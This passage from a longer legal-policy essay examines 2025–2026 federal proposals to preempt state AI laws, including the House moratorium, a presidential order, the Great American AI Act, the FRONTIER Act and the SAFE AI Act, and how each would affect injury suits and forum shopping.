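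Fixed costs weigh more on small firms. A 2019 assessment prepared for California's attorney general assumed that the state's first general privacy law would initially cost $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On those figures, a ten-person firm would pay $5,000 per employee and a 10,000-person firm would pay $200. The consultants who prepared the assessment relied partly on a survey by TrustArc, which sells privacy-compliance services and so has an interest in high estimates.

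The frontier laws largely spare small firms. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A start-up that adapts another company's model is not a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but neither act sets a fine for failing to. A small firm is more likely to face state AI rules as a lender or employer using someone else's software, under a statute such as Colorado's.

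## Federal proposals to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress could spare companies many of these costs by overriding state AI laws. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed several plans to do so, but none had become law by early December 2026. A plan's effect on forum shopping depends on whether it sets a federal rule or only removes the states' rules, whether any federal rule is a floor or a ceiling, whether it preserves injury claims under general tort law, and whether it leaves enforcement to one official in one court or to many officials in many courts.

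### A ten-year bar with no replacement

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" that restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that this moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

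Most injury suits would probably have survived the House proposal. It exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable non-AI systems, as negligence law does. In the boating case, the Supreme Court had also held that the phrase "a law or regulation" did not cover common-law claims. But the House listed civil liability among the special burdens that states could not place on AI. A state legislature therefore could not have made AI developers strictly liable by statute, although the state's judges might have reached the same result by deciding that a chatbot is a product.

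No agency would have administered the moratorium. Companies would have raised it as a defence wherever a state tried to enforce a barred rule, or asked a federal court for an injunction. xAI later asked for an injunction in Colorado, on other grounds.

Senate supporters made the moratorium a condition on federal money, then negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions, but that deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That autumn, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

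### What a president can do without Congress

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. An agency can override one by regulation, but only under powers Congress has given it. In his order of 11 December 2025, President Trump therefore relied on officials who already had some authority:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it thought onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
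- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

Each step depends on what an existing statute allows. A state could argue that Congress never attached AI conditions to the broadband money. An agency's opinion that federal law overrides state law may also carry little weight in court, as the Food and Drug Administration's did in Wyeth. The order set no national standard and did not change tort law.

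On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that proposed a single national AI standard with a light regulatory burden and opposed a new federal AI regulator. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, and very few federal rules would cover it. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, as well as control over their own use of AI.

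One White House recommendation would stop states from penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model. If Congress enacted it and courts read it to cover damages, the Tumbler Ridge families might lose their state-law claims against OpenAI, because someone else did the shooting. That bar would apply in every American court, so the families would have no reason to prefer one to another. If courts took "penalise" to mean only fines, the claims would continue.

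### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside organisations to assess their precautions. Much of this came from the states, and Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, found some of the transparency provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The draft covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

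In return, for three years states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) divides state laws into three groups. Congress would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would preempt others, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would preserve laws on the use of AI, general laws and common-law remedies, including product liability.

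Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. In practice, California's attorney general would stop enforcing SB 53 but could enforce the federal duties, as could the US Attorney General. States could not set stricter requirements in the areas the draft covers.

But the draft would block state requirements even for developers that its federal rule exempts. A start-up would no longer have to publish training-data summaries under California's AB 2013, and it would be too small to owe the new federal duties. For that company, this part of the draft would work like the moratorium. Trahan's office presents the start-up exemption as an advantage over AB 2013, which applies to developers of every size.

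### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California and New York use. Its main duties apply to developers that in three years have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also hire a licensed verification organisation.

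The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. It preserves generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes like the three frontier laws. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the narrower bill.

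The word "new" may cause disputes over whether the bill covers existing laws. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors could answer that the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and that a ban on enforcement would make little sense if every existing law survived.

A second difficulty is that the bar on state rules protects AI developers of every size, while the federal duties cover only frontier developers. The Commerce official who would run the system could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If a cheaper model turned out capable of catastrophic harm, a state could not require its developer to report on that risk, and the federal rules might not either.

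The FRONTIER Act also drops the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to that and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. But the bill would probably leave California's whistleblower protections alone, because protection from retaliation is not a developer disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Those protections are the only part of the California and New York laws under which an employee might gain by choosing which court to sue in.

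The federal Attorney General and any state attorney general who had opted in could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state suits would have to wait. The bill does not specify a court, but an older statute reserves suits for federal penalties to the federal courts. A state attorney general might still be able to choose between federal districts.

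Congress would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Apart from constitutional claims, the developer could challenge that order only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., so it could not look for a friendlier judge in Marshall or San Francisco. Congress could name a single court for these challenges and still leave every state AI law in force.

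### A Senate draft, a House floor and the midterms

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were working on another approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would create a duty of care for developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text.

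If only the government could sue for a breach of that duty, an injured person would gain nothing directly from it. If the federal duty also displaced the state duty of care, that person might be left with no claim at all. A saving clause for state claims or a federal right to sue would prevent this.

On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The plan includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but its sponsors are still writing the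 full text. Their announcement does not mention injury suits or name a court. A federal floor would normally allow such suits unless they conflicted with the federal rule.

None of these plans is close to enactment. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Other AI bills have cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that have not passed both houses by early January 2027 will lapse.

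Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers, and predicts that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Democratic committee chairs seem more likely to begin with a floor, as Jacobs and Beyer have done, though Trahan's work with Obernolte shows that some Democrats will accept a ceiling in exchange for federal duties. The president can veto whatever they pass. Axios reported in June, in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

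### What each plan does to a lawsuit

| Plan | Federal rule | Floor or ceiling | Injury claims | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | Neither, only a bar on state rules | Mostly kept | Companies' defence in any court |
| Executive order (2025) | None | Neither | Unchanged | Justice Department suits against states |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Light national standard | Ceiling on development | General law kept, with a limit on liability for others' acts | Existing agencies |
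| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Frontier safety duties | Ceiling on development for three years | Kept | Federal and state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Frontier safety duties | Ceiling on three subjects | General law kept, common law not named | Federal and state attorneys general, with emergency orders in one court |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care | Overrides state laws, extent unknown | Unknown | Federal government, with challenges in federal court |
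| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Frontier safety duties | Floor | No announced change | Civil penalties |

The table shows how preserving or ending tort claims would affect the woman in Houston, who has a $10 million injury and an equal chance of being found 45 or 55 percent at fault. It gives the average award she could expect if she proved the developer liable.

| What Congress does | Under California's rule | Under Texas's rule | Difference |
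|---|---|---|---|
| Saves state injury claims | $5 million | $2.75 million | $2.25 million |
| Ends them and creates no federal claim | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Replaces them with a federal claim that reduces damages by her share of the fault | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| Replaces them with a federal claim that has Texas's 50 percent bar | $2.75 million | $2.75 million | None |

The first row describes the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. If either became law, she would still have the same reason to sue in California. A law of the kind in the second row would end her forum shopping because she could no longer recover damages. If a jury put her fault at 45 percent, she would lose the $5.5 million she could otherwise recover, even though the two states' fault rules give the same result in that case and she would gain nothing on that issue by choosing between them.

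Congress can also remove the difference between courts while still letting injured people recover compensation, as the last two rows show. It would have to decide how much they should recover. An objection to forum shopping can't settle that amount, because either federal claim would remove the difference. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim, but only as a minimum that states could exceed, so some of the difference could remain.

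The FRONTIER Act leaves some doubt about one kind of injury claim. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the victims' families might sue the developer for concealing its safety test results. The developer could argue that a verdict would impose a "requirement" about disclosing catastrophic risk, because the Supreme Court read that word in *Riegel* to include common-law duties. The families would answer that negligence law is generally applicable and does not target AI developers, and the bill's wording supports them better. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming common-law claims in the saving clause, though a judge might still find an implied conflict, as the Court did in *Geier*.

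Apart from that possibility, the two House bills would mostly remove rules that apply to a developer whichever court hears the case, such as New York's 72-hour deadline, and keep the injury law that gives litigants a reason to prefer one court over another. Premise 4 of the argument for uniform rules, that a single federal rule would end the differences that cause forum shopping, therefore fails for both bills. This result fits the sponsors' aims, which were to control catastrophic risk and reduce duplicate regulation.

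### "Development" and "use"

The June draft would give judges a task much like sorting questions into general and local law under Swift. It defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could regulate what happens on or after deployment.

Trahan's office lists California's law requiring training-data summaries as preempted. A court would probably agree, because the summaries only describe how the developer built the model. The opposing argument is that the law regulates deployment rather than training, because it requires developers to publish the summary when a system becomes available to the public.

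A child-safety rule for chatbots is harder to classify. Suppose a state forbids any company that offers a chatbot from letting it encourage a child to self-harm. The duty applies while people use the chatbot, so it looks like a rule on use. If a filter can catch most such replies, the company can comply without changing the model. But if only retraining works reliably, the state has in effect told the developer how to train the model. Bullock thinks laws like this, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, might or might not survive. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to remain unaffected.

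The draft would probably preempt only part of Colorado's new act. The Texas lender's duty to explain a refused mortgage concerns the use of AI. The Californian developer's duty to tell the lender what kinds of data trained the software is closer to development, although the developer performs it when supplying a finished product. Bullock expects the draft to preempt the act, but a judge could strike out the developer's duty and keep the lender's.

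So only one of the three falls fairly clearly on one side. Developers also keep changing a chatbot after its release, and each fine-tuning run on a model already in use prepares the next version for deployment. A state's order to fix a deployed product may therefore be an order about development.

The phrase "specifically regulating" in the June draft adds another uncertainty, because no existing preemption statute uses it. Bullock compares it with a federal law on junk email that preempts state laws only if they "expressly" regulate the subject, which a judge can determine by reading the state law. Under the June draft, he expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in the slaughterhouse case, so that states could not avoid preemption by describing a training rule as a sales rule. That approach protects Congress's purpose but makes results harder to predict.

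The comparison with Swift has limits, because a preemption statute binds both state and federal judges, and the Supreme Court can settle for all of them how to classify a law. But that may take a long time. The pesticide clause dates from 1972, and the Court did not decide how it applied to Roundup's warnings until 2026. A three-year clause could expire before the Court heard a case about it.

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of the problem by listing subjects instead of stages in a model's life. All three sample rules would probably survive it, because they do not concern catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether a state could require developers to report every suicide that a chatbot may have encouraged. The bill bars state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and a suicide could count as a safety incident, although the federal duty to report covers only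 far more serious events. A court might well read the clause narrowly, because its heading refers to frontier AI and the sponsors describe it as limited to catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the exception for minors would save the state's rule only as it applies to children.

### The argument over a national market

Supporters of these bills mostly make an economic argument. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises "clear rules of the road", and Trahan refers in it to a single national standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". A company that sells one model everywhere does benefit from one rule.

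The best reply is that the bill would override the frontier laws, which cause companies the least trouble because they already share most of their text. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place the more varied laws on hiring, lending, chatbots and privacy, which apply to far more businesses. The patchwork argument therefore supports the broad June draft better than the narrow July bill, but the June draft lost the support of groups such as Public Knowledge because it was so broad. A defender of the July bill can answer that Illinois has already added an audit requirement, and that it is easier to stop three laws from diverging now than to reconcile twenty later.

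Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2024 for a "learning period" in which governments hold back from regulating AI while they find out which dangers are real. Congress set a precedent with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which suspended new state taxes on internet access for three years, and the industry grew quickly. But that act did not suspend the states' injury and consumer laws, so it is a poor model for a bar on safety rules. Governments also learn about dangers partly through the incident reports and audits that a broad moratorium would stop. And Congress kept extending the tax moratorium until it made it permanent in 2016, so states have some reason to doubt that a three-year bar on their AI laws would end on time.

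Bullock seems to make the best case for federal rules, although he opposes the June draft as written. Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete by being lenient, and the statute gives state officials no clear power to write rules against this. The Commerce Department could license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and revise its standards as models change. Bullock also thinks the federal government needs to build this expertise before a crisis. In June 2026 the government used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock sees such improvised measures as a sign that Congress should set up a lawful process.

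This argument supports federal capacity, but Congress could build that capacity while leaving state laws in force. Preemption supporters' best reply is that there might be no bipartisan bill without a trade. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws, and Trahan accepted preemption in exchange for audits and reporting duties. The SAFE AI Act will test whether such a trade is necessary, because Maloy, a Republican, has supported federal duties without barring stricter state laws.

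### The argument for the states

In May 2025 forty attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the moratorium. Their main objection was that it would remove consumers' protection without a federal replacement. That objection was strong against the moratorium but is weaker against a bill that sets federal duties and lets state attorneys general enforce them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised a better objection in 2026 when he told Roll Call that the June draft takes the current floor "and turns it into a federal ceiling", which stops states from responding to new harms. State legislatures could not add duties that Congress had missed, even though state attorneys general could enforce the federal ones.

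Bullock considers this the most serious drawback of the June draft. He expects models to become more dangerous and states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A sponsor might reply that the Commerce Department could update the federal rules without a new statute. How well that works depends on who runs the department, and Bullock notes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

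CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* repeats, for frontier AI, the old claim that states are useful laboratories, and the history of these bills supports it. California wrote a disclosure law, New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added audits. The FRONTIER Act includes all three measures, which Congress could hardly have borrowed from the states if the ten-year moratorium had passed. The best reply is that an experiment should end when it has produced a result, and that the people of other states never agreed to take part. That reply would be more convincing if there were results, but even California's law, the oldest of the three, has been in force for less than a year.

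Hung, another critic of the moratorium, favours cooperative federalism, in which the federal and state governments share the work. Trahan's office uses the same phrase for the June draft and compares it to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is only partly apt, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states regulate factories more strictly than federal law does, though it reserves most standards for new cars to the federal government and California. Under the June draft, states would help enforce the rules on AI development but not write them. A company might fairly answer that if every state could add duties, it would have many rules again. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors accept that result, unlike Obernolte and Trahan.

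None of these arguments depends on a litigant's choice of court. Obernolte and Trahan want developers to follow one set of safety rules, and the attorneys general want states to remain free to write their own. They would still disagree if a single judge heard every AI lawsuit in the country.
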